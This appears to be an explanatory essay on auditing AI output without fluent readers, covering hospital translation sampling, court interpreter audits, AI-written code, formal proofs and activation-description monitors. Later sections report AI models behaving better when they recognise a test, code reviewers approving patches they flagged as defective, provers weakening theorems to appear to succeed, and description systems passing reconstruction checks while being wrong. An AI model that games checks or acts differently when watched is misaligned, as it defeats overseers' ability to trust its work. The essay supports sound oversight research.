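| Chinese | 500 | 52% | 260 | 10 | 5.2 |
| Somali | 200 | 92% | 184 | 4 | 3.7 |
| All | 10,000 | 12% | 1,197 | 200 | about 24 |

The hospital has set its threshold at 20%, roughly the highest error rate among Seattle's professional translators in any language. The professionals would have failed a much stricter threshold, such as 5%, in all four languages. The combined sample would probably show an error rate of about 12%, so the software would pass even though nearly every Somali section is wrong.

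Repeating the combined audit every few months wouldn't help much. Suppose the Somali error rate had started at 13%, the professionals' rate in Seattle, and a new version of the software raised it to 92%. The combined rate would rise only from 10.4% to 12.0%, or about three more errors in a sample of 200. Chance alone often causes bigger changes between samples.

The hospital can avoid this problem by stratifying, which means sampling each language separately. With 50 sections per language, the graders do the same amount of work. A typical result might be:

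| Language | Errors in 50 sections | Estimated rate | 95% confidence interval | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4 | 8% | 2% to 19% | Continue |
| Vietnamese | 21 | 42% | 28% to 57% | Stop unreviewed use |
| Chinese | 26 | 52% | 37% to 66% | Stop unreviewed use |
| Somali | 46 | 92% | 81% to 98% | Stop unreviewed use |

At the 20% threshold, the hospital acts if it finds 10 or more errors in 50 sections. A language with a true error rate of 7% would reach that number in about one audit in 500, and one with a true rate of 41% would almost always reach it. At a true rate of exactly 20%, the hospital would act a little more than half the time. To catch such cases reliably, it needs a larger sample or a lower threshold.

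To calculate an overall error rate from the separate samples, the hospital has to weight each language by its share of the work. This gives an estimate of about 13%. The unweighted rate, 97 errors in 200 sections or 48.5%, is too high because it gives Somali the same weight as Spanish.

Stratifying makes the Spanish estimate less precise, because the sample now has 50 Spanish sections instead of about 180. Showing that the Spanish rate is below 10% would take far more reading. For example, 35 errors in 500 sections would give a confidence interval of about 4.9% to 9.6%. Detecting a very high error rate takes fewer sections. If nine of ten Somali sections contained an error, the true rate would almost certainly be above 50%, so a hospital that can get a Somali reader for just one afternoon should still run the audit.

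Risk levels need separate samples for the same reason, since many accurate appointment reminders can hide bad medication schedules. With two risk levels and four languages, the hospital has eight groups, so sampling 50 items from each makes 400. If a group has only a few documents a month, the qualified reader may as well read them all.

### When qualified readers disagree

These calculations depend on graders who can recognize errors. Grading can be demanding. For example, the 13 pediatric visits Flores and colleagues recorded for their 2003 study produced 474 pages of transcripts. If two graders often disagree about what counts as an error, an audit that uses only one of them partly measures that grader's habits.

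The agreement score of 0.31 in the LingualAI trial is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 0 means agreement is no better than chance. Alpha is more informative than the percentage of matching grades when errors are rare. Suppose two graders each flag five of 100 translations, but only one translation is flagged by both. Their grades match on 92% of the translations, but alpha is only about 0.16 because they agree on just one of the nine that either of them flagged.

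In the LingualAI trial, Singh and colleagues deliberately asked for independent first impressions, and they attribute much of the disagreement to some raters being stricter than others. Agreement, measured by alpha, was highest for terminology (0.41) and lowest for pacing (0.24), perhaps because a wrong term is easier to identify than an awkward rhythm. At least half the scores on every measure were a perfect 5, which can keep alpha low even when raters mostly agree. Few clinicians rated the last scenario, partly because of fatigue, so a hospital should not give its auditors more than they can read carefully.

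The radiologists in Heidelberg agreed even less about scores. Seibold and colleagues report an alpha of 0.078 for the five-point ratings that eight readers gave to the same 30 reports. Requiring low ratings from at least two readers instead of one cut the number of failing reports from 18 to 8. A hospital could halve its apparent failure rate by changing how it combines grades, which is another reason to choose the rule in advance.

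The same radiologists agreed much more when they corrected the text. Their corrected versions had an average similarity of 83 out of 100 on BLEU, the measure of shared words and phrases. This figure somewhat overstates their agreement, because all eight started from the same draft and wording that nobody changed counts as a match. But they also often corrected the same mistake, even when they worded the correction differently.

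Six of the eight graders were still in specialist training, and nobody had tested their English, so professional translators might have agreed more. Even so, asking graders for corrections is sensible. A score of 3 could mean a wrong diagnosis or a clumsy style, but a correction shows exactly what the grader objected to. A doctor who can't read the translation can then ask for an English explanation of that change and judge whether it matters medically.

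### Planting errors to test the graders

If two graders disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but they can also agree and both miss an error. To measure how often graders miss errors, the hospital can plant errors in copies of good translations and mix the copies into the audit. Oksanen used this method to test software on machinery manuals.

Suppose the hospital plants 20 errors and the graders catch 15, or 75%. If they also find six real errors in 200 translations, the best estimate of the actual number is 6 / 0.75 = 8, which raises the estimated error rate from 3% to 4%. This correction is uncertain because catching 15 of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate from 51% to 91%. The number of real errors could therefore be between about 7 and 12, before allowing for chance in the sample of translations.

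The artificial errors that Seibold and colleagues used to train their program are a good starting point for medical text. They include wrong terms, misread abbreviations, the wrong body part or side, altered numbers, untranslated passages, and changes to negation or certainty, such as "possible fracture" becoming "fracture". The hospital should calculate the catch rate for each type, because a grader who spots every wrong number may still overlook a missing "possible".

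Someone who knows the language has to write most planted errors, but a supervisor who doesn't know it can still plant some, for example by changing "5 mg" to "50 mg". The supervisor can also keep the answer key and score the graders. The altered copies must stay out of patients' records, where the planted errors could harm patients.

Graders may catch planted errors more easily than real ones, since people who invent errors tend to invent noticeable ones, so the measured catch rate is likely too high. The hospital should also plant errors in texts for the translators who do its routine reviews. Green proposes that agencies prove their human oversight works before relying on it, which requires this kind of evidence.

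### Estimating missed errors with two graders

A hospital can also estimate the number of missed errors without planting any, by having two graders read the same translations separately. Suppose the first finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, with 18 in common. The second grader found 18 of the 30 errors that the first had found, or 60%. If the second grader catches 60% of all errors, then the 24 they found are 60% of the total, and the total is 40:

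30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together the graders found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), so they missed about four. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the total anywhere from 36 to about 45.

The estimate assumes independence, meaning that the second grader is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as an error the first one found. In practice, both graders tend to catch the glaring errors and miss the subtle ones. Suppose the translations contain another 20 errors involving a medical term that both graders learned incorrectly. The graders would still find 30 and 24 errors, with 18 in common, and the formula would still give 40, but the true total would be 60. The estimate is therefore usually too low. Choosing graders with different training, such as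 a translator and a bilingual nurse, should reduce the problem.

The estimate can also be too high. If one grader concentrates on doses and the other on grammar, they will find few of the same errors even if each is thorough. False alarms also raise the estimate. If six of the first grader's 30 errors turned out to be acceptable translations that the second grader had rightly left alone, the estimate would fall to 24 × 24 / 18 = 32. A third qualified reader should therefore check the errors that only one grader reported before anyone calculates the estimate.

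### An audit of court interpreters

The courts of England and Wales have audited their interpreters since about 2016. The Ministry of Justice pays a company, The Language Shop, to check interpreters supplied by other firms. Two of its directors described the work to the House of Lords Public Services Committee in *Interpreting and Translation in the Courts Service* (2024). Assessors usually sit in the public gallery and grade the interpreter against set criteria. They attempt this for 1% of bookings, or about 2,000 a year. An interpreter who fails has to take a second test, in which the assessor grades them interpreting a role-played conversation.

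The assessors have all worked as court interpreters. Their training takes up to three weeks and includes trial assessments, which candidates repeat until the company is satisfied. The audit pass rate was about 70% when the program began and had risen to nearly 85% by late 2024. Sam Lingard, one of the directors, attributes much of the rise to the audits. That is plausible, because failing has consequences, but changes in recruitment or in which bookings the assessors chose could also have raised the rate.

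The assessors choose bookings where they have a good chance of completing an assessment, and they give priority to interpreters they haven't assessed recently. This is a good way to find weak interpreters, but an interpreter who works twice a month may count for as much as one who works every day. The pass rate therefore describes the interpreters better than it describes the hearings, and a rate of 85% doesn't mean that 85% of bookings had adequate interpreting.

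Even with that caveat, complaints suggest far fewer problems than assessments do. In *Government response to the Public Services Committee's report on Interpreting services*, the courts minister, Sackman (2025), puts complaints about interpreters' quality at 0.01% of completed bookings. About 15% of assessments end in a fail, a rate 1,500 times as high. Some fails may involve faults too small to affect a case, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large difference. The Lords committee had concluded that it is "extremely challenging for non-interpreters to identify poor quality interpreting". Even people who notice a problem may not report it. Barristers explain in Counsel's *disconnect the state of court language services* that when something goes wrong, they and the judge concentrate on keeping the case on track, and that it is up to the judge to have the court service complain.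 A hospital that relied on complaints from doctors would probably miss most errors too.

The government also argues that quality must be high enough because it knows of no hearing in which poor interpreting changed the outcome. That argument is weak. Assessors grade the interpreting and don't investigate its effect on outcomes. Even if they had investigated outcomes in all 2,000 of a year's assessments, chosen at random, and found no effect, poor interpreting could still have changed the outcome in as many as 0.15% of the year's 200,000 bookings, or about 300.

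The audit also leaves out some of the most sensitive work. Assessors don't enter closed courts, where many family cases are heard, and from the gallery they can't judge an interpreter who whispers to a defendant. Sackman replies that interpreters don't work only in closed settings, so assessors will eventually see each of them elsewhere. That helps identify interpreters who are weak everywhere, but someone who copes well with short questions in open court may do worse when whispering a continuous translation of a long argument.

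Some languages have only two or three working interpreters in the country, who know one another and are often unwilling to grade each other's work. In the four-language example, a separate Somali sample exposed the failure, but the hospital needed a Somali reader to grade it.

Contracts due to start in October 2026 call for an independent review of the assessors and more risk-based sampling, such as giving priority to interpreters who have been working in closed courts. Targeting should find more problems per assessment, but it makes the pass rate even less representative. An audit that is also meant to estimate the overall error rate should select part of its sample at random.

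The Ministry of Justice was asked in Parliament about the qualifications of 59 people who had failed spot checks since January 2019. It gave 62 results, because three people had failed in two languages. Thirty-nine were for people with a Level 6 qualification, which The Language Shop considers the right standard for court work. The answer omits how many people at each level the assessors checked, so it doesn't show whether better-qualified interpreters fail more often. Lingard told the committee that interpreters with lesser qualifications are more likely to fall short.

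A minister told Parliament in September 2025 that the government collects data on quality failures but doesn't publish it because it is sensitive, according to Parallel Parliament's *Interpreting Services in the Courts (Public Services Committee Report)* (2025). Interpreters have a fair interest in privacy, but failure rates by language and type of hearing, published with the number of assessments behind each, would rarely identify anyone except in languages with very few interpreters. Hospitals could publish such rates for their translation systems more easily, because the rates would describe software rather than people.

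Few other organizations run such audits. The Language Shop offers the same service through a purchasing agreement open to many public bodies, but told the committee that no other part of government had taken it up. Cost is one obstacle, because an assessor may travel three hours to a hearing and find that the court has postponed it. Written translations are much easier to audit because they are already on file and a reader anywhere can grade them.

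### Patients and errors outside the sample

An audit of 200 sections out of 10,000 leaves 9,800 unread. If it finds serious errors in 8% of Spanish sections, hundreds of patients have probably received one, and the hospital doesn't know who most of them are. When a grader finds a serious error, staff should call that patient at once and look for other patients with the same error. In the Seattle test, 27 of the 34 instructions consisted of ready-made text, so a mistake in one document may appear in many others. The audit can't help patients whose errors nobody finds, but it can help future patients if the hospital acts on the results.

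Audits usually miss rare catastrophic errors. To have a 95% chance of including an error that occurs once in 10,000 sections, graders would have to read nearly 30,000 sections, about three times as many as the example hospital translates in three months. If such an error could kill someone, the hospital needs a check on every document, such as a translator's review of all medication schedules or the simple program that compares numbers and units. The hospital can then use the audit to estimate how often errors get past that check.

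An audit also depends on the producer working the same way whether or not anyone is checking. An interpreter who recognizes the assessor in the gallery may take more care than usual, and recognition is especially likely in a language with only three interpreters. Researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 that leading AI models could often tell test conversations from ordinary use, and that some wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. In some experiments, models misbehaved less when they appeared to recognize a test.

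That research mostly covered safety or behavior tests of general-purpose models, and it doesn't show that models translate more carefully when tested. But the risk that they do is a reason for a hospital to select its sample at random from translations it has already given to patients. A fixed set of test documents, submitted in one batch with the names removed, looks different from a day's ordinary work. When the sample is selected afterward, the system can't detect during translation which documents a grader will read.

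## Applying these methods to code, proofs and a model's internal states

Many people read both English and Chinese, so a hospital can usually find someone to check a translation eventually. Other AI work is harder to check. AI systems now write programs for people who cannot program and proofs that few mathematicians have time to follow. Researchers also use AI to describe in English what happens inside a model, although nobody can read the activity itself. Four questions that matter for translation also apply to these kinds of work.

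| | Who can read it? | What check is independent of the producer? | Can a qualified reader grade a sample? | What usually stays unread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Programmers | Running the program on cases the producer did not choose | Yes | Most of the code |
| Proof | Specialists with enough time | A program that checks every logical step | Yes, and the theorem's statement matters most | The proof |
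| Description of a model's internal state | Anyone can read the description, but nobody can read the activity | Changing the activity and watching what the model does | Only where researchers know the right answer | The activity |

### Testing a program without reading it

Suppose a manager at an aircraft maintenance company asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, for a program that lists the aircraft due for inspection. The manager cannot program. A programmer would be a qualified reader, but the company may not employ one.

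People in this position generally know that the code may be wrong. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 people who "vibe code", meaning they describe a program in ordinary language and judge the result mostly by running it. Non-coders, novices and professional developers had broadly similar views of the code's strengths and weaknesses, but their ability to evaluate, debug and verify it depended on experience. More warnings would therefore do little for the manager, who needs a check that doesn't require reading code.

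A manager who can't read a program can still test it by running it on a chosen case and comparing the result with the right answer. Suppose the program lists aircraft due for inspection, and the company inspects an aircraft after 100 flight hours or 50 landings, whichever comes first. The manager can enter an aircraft with 120 hours and 10 landings. If the program doesn't list it, the program is wrong, probably because it waits for both limits.

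*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) used an error of this kind in an experiment on AI code review. The researchers planted one error in each of five short programs, each of which broke a rule of the program's field that the code didn't state. The maintenance program waited until both limits were reached, when reaching either one should have been enough. A tax program applied a single rate to a person's whole income instead of a separate rate to each bracket.

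How often AI reviewers caught the error ranged from never to always, depending on the program. The flat tax error was visible from the arithmetic. Another program used the wrong formula to estimate interest rates between known dates, and all five AI reviews of it raised a different issue and declared the program correct. A panel of four models from three families showed the same range of results. Five programs are too few to estimate a general catch rate, but the failures make sense because a reviewer who doesn't know which rule a company follows can't tell that the code breaks it.

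The manager can't read the code but knows the rule it should follow, and so is well qualified to write the test. Similarly, a bookkeeper who can't program can work out that someone earning $60,000 owes $10,000 in tax if the rate is 10% on the first $20,000 and 20% on the rest. If the program gives $12,000, it is charging 20% on everything.

Tests cover only the cases someone thought to try. A manager who tested the program with a new aircraft and a heavily used one would get the right answer for both, because the error changes the answer only when an aircraft has passed one limit but not the other. The manager is also unlikely to notice from ordinary use that a program stores passwords insecurely.

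The tests should also come from someone other than the coding agent. An agent that misunderstands the inspection rule will probably write the same misunderstanding into its tests, and the program will pass them all. The manager can avoid this by listing a dozen aircraft beforehand, with the correct answer for each, and keeping some of them from the agent.

### Describing code in words

The manager could also back-translate the finished program by asking a second AI model to explain it in English without seeing the original request.

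Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, made the trip in the other direction to compare language models. Their procedure had four steps:

1. A model describes a piece of existing code in no more than 128 characters.
2. The researchers remove the code and put the description in its place.
3. The same model writes new code from the description.
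4. The new code goes through the tests that the old code passed.

The last step avoids many of the false alarms that back-translated text causes, because two programs that look different can still pass the same tests.

On a standard set of programming problems, the share of successful round trips correlated at 0.96 with the models' ordinary scores. Somers had found a correlation of −0.04 when comparing translation systems by their round trips. Judging the code by its behavior instead of its wording probably explains much of the improvement. The comparison was also easier because the seven models ranged from very weak to fairly strong, with ordinary scores between 19.5% and 75.6%. This correlation can help someone choose a model, but it doesn't show whether a particular program is correct.

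Allamanis and colleagues also measured how often a model could restore the code when the gap contained only an instruction to implement something, with no useful description. They subtracted that rate from the round-trip score and called the difference the "lift".

| Model | Round trips that succeeded | Success without a real description | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano 2 | 18.9% | 15.2% | 3.7 points |
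| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 40.2% | 9.8% | 30.4 points |

The description made little difference for Gemini Nano 2, because when the model succeeded, it could usually guess the missing code from the code around it. A back-translator who has seen the English original can likewise succeed without relying on the translation. Allamanis and colleagues also warn that a model trained to succeed at round trips might learn to copy the code into the "description" and get a perfect score without describing anything.

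The manager's version of the check can hide errors in a similar way. Programmers name the parts of a program and add comments explaining what each part is for. If the faulty inspection program has a part named "due_at_either_limit", the second model may describe what the name suggests instead of what the code does. Removing the comments and using neutral names should reduce that risk. Even then, running the program on the aircraft with 120 hours and 10 landings tests the rule better than reading a description of it.

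### How often reviewers catch faults in code

A company can also have people or AI systems review its code. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 584 proposed software changes, each with a known fault. The strongest reviewer found only about a third of the faults, and Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found 8.1%.

The test was probably harder than everyday review. The faults came from problems that users and developers had reported in open-source projects, so they had got past whatever review those projects did. People probably wrote most of this code, and AI-written code may fail differently. Still, if an AI reviewer reports no faults, a manager shouldn't treat that as strong evidence that the program is sound.

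An AI reviewer's approval is also weak evidence because the reviewer may notice a defect and approve the patch anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) gave Claude 5.5 models patches (changes meant to fix or extend a program) that were plausible but wrong. At its high-effort setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches and named the defect in 16 of those reviews. In 163 reviews across the experiment, the models raised a specific concern about how the code worked but still approved the patch.

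A manager who looked only at the verdict would have missed those warnings, although they were in plain English. A sensible rule would be to accept a change only after someone has resolved every specific concern in its review, for example by testing the case it describes. This would delay some good code, because reviewers raise concerns about correct programs too.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that AI reviewers often focused on different aspects of the code than human reviewers did. Using both should therefore catch more faults than using either alone, provided that the differences concern real faults rather than taste.

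There is better evidence on how often human reviewers look at AI-written code than on how much they catch. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes per quarter in open-source AI projects. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did show signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. The rate fell below 30% among "fleet operators", contributors whose work showed strong signs of automation.

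These figures include both careful reviews and quick approvals, without distinguishing them. A company can measure the share of errors its reviewers catch by planting errors in copies of its code, as a hospital can with translations.

A company without programmers can hire one to audit a random sample of changes. Sampling alone is riskier for code than for most translations, because a faulty line may run for every customer, while a mistranslated instruction typically harms one patient. The programmer should therefore also read every change that affects payments, passwords or data deletion.

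### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematicians can check a proof without reading it. They write the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. Lean applies the same rules whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, so the producer's misconceptions don't affect the check. A proof also covers every case its theorem describes, not only the cases someone tested.

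A useful example is the invariant subspace problem, the famous mathematical question of whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. An operator moves the points of a space around according to certain rules, and a subspace is like a line or plane through the space's zero point. "Nontrivial" rules out the zero point alone and the whole space, because every operator maps each of these into itself. An AI system could show that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such subspace.

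A supervisor who trusts the checker doesn't need to follow the construction, but someone has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem. If the formal statement left out "infinite-dimensional", a one-dimensional space, which is a line, would qualify. A line has no subspaces except the zero point and itself, so any operator on it would count as a counterexample. The checker would then accept a proof of a few lines that didn't answer the real question.

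Leaving out "separable", however, would do no harm. Every operator on a non-separable Hilbert space has a subspace of the required kind, so a counterexample could only come from a separable one. Only someone who knows the mathematics could tell which of the two omissions ruins the result.

### Errors in formal statements

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a simpler example, the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, form a compact set. The paper compares three formal versions:

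- **A faithful version.** It includes all the conditions, among them that the set contains at least one point.
- **A version without that condition.** It is false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum.
- **A trivial version.** It amounts to the claim that, for each point in the set, some point has a value at least as high. That is always true, because the point itself will do.

Lean accepts all three as properly written statements, but it won't accept a proof of the false one. If a missing condition makes a theorem false, the error will be noticed when nobody can prove it. A statement that has become too weak is more dangerous because it is easier to prove than the real theorem.

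An AI system asked for a finished proof may end up proving a weaker statement than the one intended. The instructions given to the AI in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) forbid several ways of doing this, such as weakening a condition, substituting a lesser result, or choosing definitions that leave nothing to prove. If the AI can't prove the intended statement, it must leave a visible gap, which Lean marks with the word "sorry", rather than prove a "dishonest theorem".

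Such errors are common. In a pilot study for *The Faithfulness Gap*, 19% of an AI system's formal statements in graduate-level analysis changed the original meaning. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested eight systems on 227 university-level statements. Lean accepted about 198 (87.2%) of the statements written by one AI agent, but an AI judge accepted only about 131 (57.7%) as faithful to the original. People reviewed the 67 statements on which Lean and the judge differed and confirmed errors in 54, so more than a quarter of the statements that Lean accepted had the wrong meaning.

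The agent could see Lean's error messages and try again, which accounted for most of the increase in the number of statements that Lean accepted. But nearly half of the increase consisted of statements that failed the judge's test of meaning.

The rate depends heavily on the system. For two of the models in the study, other AI models later reviewed 54 rejected statements and classified only 4 as real errors, so the judge had mostly been too strict. In a spot audit, the judge agreed with the majority of human readers on 91.5% of a random sample. It seldom accepted an unfaithful statement, which is a more important error to avoid than rejecting a faithful one.

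### Translating formal statements back into English

Researchers also check formal statements by translating them back into English, a method called back-translation. *FMC* (2025) used it on competition problems because language models were better at translating Lean into English than at writing Lean, although the extra step adds some noise, according to the paper.

*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) gives a more exact rule for comparing a back-translation with the original than a doctor can apply to a translated page. One model translates the Lean statement into English without seeing the textbook. Another then judges whether the back-translation implies the original textbook statement and whether the original implies the back-translation. The table applies this rule to an invented theorem, "The method works for every step size up to 0.1."

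| Back-translation | Implies the original? | Implied by the original? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "…up to 0.1" | Yes | Yes | 3, faithful |
| "…up to 0.2" | Yes | No | 2, stronger but acceptable |
| "…up to 0.05" | No | Yes | 1, usually a failure |

Under the rule, the direction of a mismatch matters. If a theorem covers step sizes up to 0.1, a proof for all step sizes up to 0.2 is enough, but a proof up to 0.05 leaves part of the theorem unproved. A doctor comparing two versions of a discharge instruction can't classify the differences as clearly.

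Back-translation can still hide errors in mathematics. A model that recognizes a famous theorem may write down the textbook version, much as Oksanen's trained model restored the usual "must" to machinery manuals. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reduces this risk by removing comments that may reveal the intended meaning from the Lean code before translating it. A model also compares the Lean statement directly with the original. Two further checks test the statement numerically and look for vacuous claims, which are true only because nothing satisfies their conditions.

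The paper overstates back-translation by describing it as a guarantee that the Lean statement has kept its meaning. The model that translates the statement back may make the same mistake as the model that wrote it. But the paper is right to combine checks that fail in different ways, since the numerical check doesn't depend on a model's reading of the statement the way back-translation does.

For an important theorem, a mathematician should still read the formal statement and every definition it relies on, which are usually much shorter than the proof. For a library of thousands of AI-written statements, a mathematician could check a random sample to estimate how often they are wrong. Any proof that relies on an unread statement could still inherit an error from it.

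### Turning a model's internal activity into text

An AI model's internal state is harder to read than code or proofs. As a language model processes text, it represents its state at each point as a long list of numbers called an activation. These numbers influence what the model writes next, but a person cannot understand them by reading them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that translates a model's activations into English. It uses two language models, both adapted from the one under study. The first receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The second tries to recreate the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both models when the recreated activation is close to the original.

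The score is the "fraction of variance explained":

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the rebuilder's error is 3, the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A perfect copy scores 1. The systems that Anthropic trained for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions have helped researchers find real problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, so the researchers suspected the training data. There they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

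Descriptions of a model's activations can also contain information that the model doesn't give when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. It was generally more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the essays. A much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, did far better from the text alone, so the benefit depends on the model.

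### Why a good reconstruction can mislead

The method resembles back-translation, but the back-translator is not independent. The describer and the rebuilder train together, so they can develop conventions that work for them but mislead a human reader. If the describer always wrote "a recipe" for activations produced by legal contracts, the rebuilder could learn to reconstruct those activations from "a recipe".

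*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment close to this. Before the joint training, the describer learns from sample descriptions written by Claude. The researchers trained one system with ordinary samples and another with samples that Claude had deliberately made false. They then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether the finished systems' claims fitted the text.

| Samples used to start the describer | Reconstruction score | Plausible claims |
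|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The second system rebuilt the activations almost as well, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. These are hidden errors, because the round trip succeeded even though the text in the middle was almost entirely wrong.

A likely reason is that even Claude's false samples usually quoted the last words of the text correctly. A third system, trained only on the part of each description about the final word, scored 0.67. A few accurate words may therefore be enough to recover most of the activation, even if the rest of the description is false.

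The experiment used a small, older model and limited training data. Anthropic's system for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more accurate. About 64% of its claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about particular people or things and 24% of its claims about details. Yet its reconstruction score, 0.61, was lower than those of both systems in the table. A supervisor who chose a system by its reconstruction score would have picked one of the less accurate systems.

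More training doesn't necessarily help either. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions revealed when a book was written, and whether they mentioned a plausible method for a mathematics problem that the model had solved without showing its work. Performance on both tests improved early in training and then declined, while reconstruction continued to improve. They also tried rewarding the describer for true claims and penalizing it for false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges.

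### Checking a description by changing the model

A supervisor can check a claim about the text against the text. If a description mentions a king and the passage doesn't, the claim is false. The claims that matter are usually about what the model is doing with the text, and those are harder to check.

In an example from *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), a description might note that an activation occurs on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the rebuilder to reconstruct the activation. If someone replaced the second part with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words shifted the rebuilt numbers. A good score therefore shows that a description identifies an activation, but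 not that it explains what the activation does.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the rebuilder could separate true claims about the text from false ones by deleting claims one at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the results for individual claims were so noisy that the researchers call the rebuilder only a weak check. They advise users to look for recurring themes and to give more weight to a claim that appears at several neighboring points in the text.

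A better check is to change the model's activation and see whether the model behaves as expected from the description. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the description at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the words related to "rabbit" in the description with words related to "mouse", used the rebuilder to convert both versions into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

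This is much stronger evidence than reconstruction, because the change could have failed to affect the model under study. Šekrst and Geld accept that the evidence connects the activation to the rhyme, but they point out that such checks are hardest where supervisors most need them. For example, Anthropic's descriptions often suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested, and did so less often when researchers made the prompts more realistic. That is consistent with Claude suspecting a test, but also with the activation merely encoding that a prompt looked artificial, and there is no record of Claude's suspicions to check the descriptions against.

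Researchers can get around this by testing the descriptions on models with a planted secret, where the correct answer is known. Bazzani and Mossing used models trained to conceal a particular word and counted how often the descriptions revealed it. Such tests only cover secrets that researchers have planted, so a description system that finds a hidden word may still miss a motive that nobody deliberately trained into the model.

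AI companies already use these descriptions despite their faults. Lindsey (2026), who heads the work, explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

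That is a reasonable use of an imperfect check. A worrying description gives an investigator something to test, and if it is a false alarm, the investigator loses some time. But a harmless description is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because the describer may have omitted or misdescribed the part that mattered.

### Where the comparison with translation breaks down

People who supervise code and proofs can get evidence that no translator can offer. *Vibe coding* (2025) points out that people can run a program and see what it does, while checking a generated document may require reading it line by line. The closest a doctor can come to running a Chinese discharge instruction is to watch the patient measure out a dose, which tests one instruction with one patient. The maintenance manager can test a program on a hundred aircraft in an afternoon, and a mathematician can rely on a proof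 checker for cases that nobody will ever try.

These checks work only if someone has stated correctly what the program should do or what the theorem means. The manager can do that without help for the inspection program, but the invariant subspace problem requires a mathematician, who doesn't have to verify the proof because the checker does that.

A supervisor checking a model's internal states has less to rely on than the doctor. If two translators disagree about whether a Chinese word means a blood thinner or soybeans, the hospital can ask another person who reads Chinese, but no one can read activations directly. Anthropic therefore used Claude's summaries of the text the model had been processing as the sample descriptions to start training its describer, because no person could write down what the activations meant.

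## When no qualified reader exists

A hospital without a Somali translator can look for one, but nobody can read a model's activations. More outputs may lack a qualified reader as AI systems learn things that no human knows. Without such a reader, nobody can grade spot audits or measure how often an automatic check misses errors.

### Two languages and no bilingual speaker

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, used translation to explain the problem in *"Unsupervised" translation as a safety problem* (2020). Suppose people have plenty of text in English and in Klingon, the alien language from *Star Trek*, but no translations between the two and no bilingual speakers. A language model trained on all of it becomes fluent in both. The task is to get the model to explain in English, as well as it can, what a Klingon sentence means.

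The argument that this is hard runs roughly as follows:

1. A model that predicts both languages well has, in some sense, learned what their words mean. It should be able to take in a Klingon sentence and express the same idea in English.
2. Learning to predict text doesn't teach the model to translate. Someone has to reward good translations.
3. Developers usually do this by having people compare two answers and choose the better one. A person who knows no Klingon can only judge which English sentence sounds better.
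4. The reward therefore depends on how believable a translation sounds, and a false translation can sound more believable than the true one.
5. Hiring better-informed people helps only while such people exist. Future models will learn by searching through plans or by running their own code, and no human will have the resulting knowledge.

Suppose a Klingon sentence means "The frog is owed an apology." The model offers that translation and another, "The frog is sitting on a rock." Most raters would choose the second, and training would make the model produce more translations like it. Later ratings wouldn't correct the mistake, because the raters still wouldn't know Klingon.

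The least certain premise is that the model has learned to connect the two languages. It might be fluent in each without linking the Klingon word for "frog" to the English one. In that case, it has no knowledge of the correct translation to draw on, and the supervisor can't tell, because its translations would sound just as fluent.

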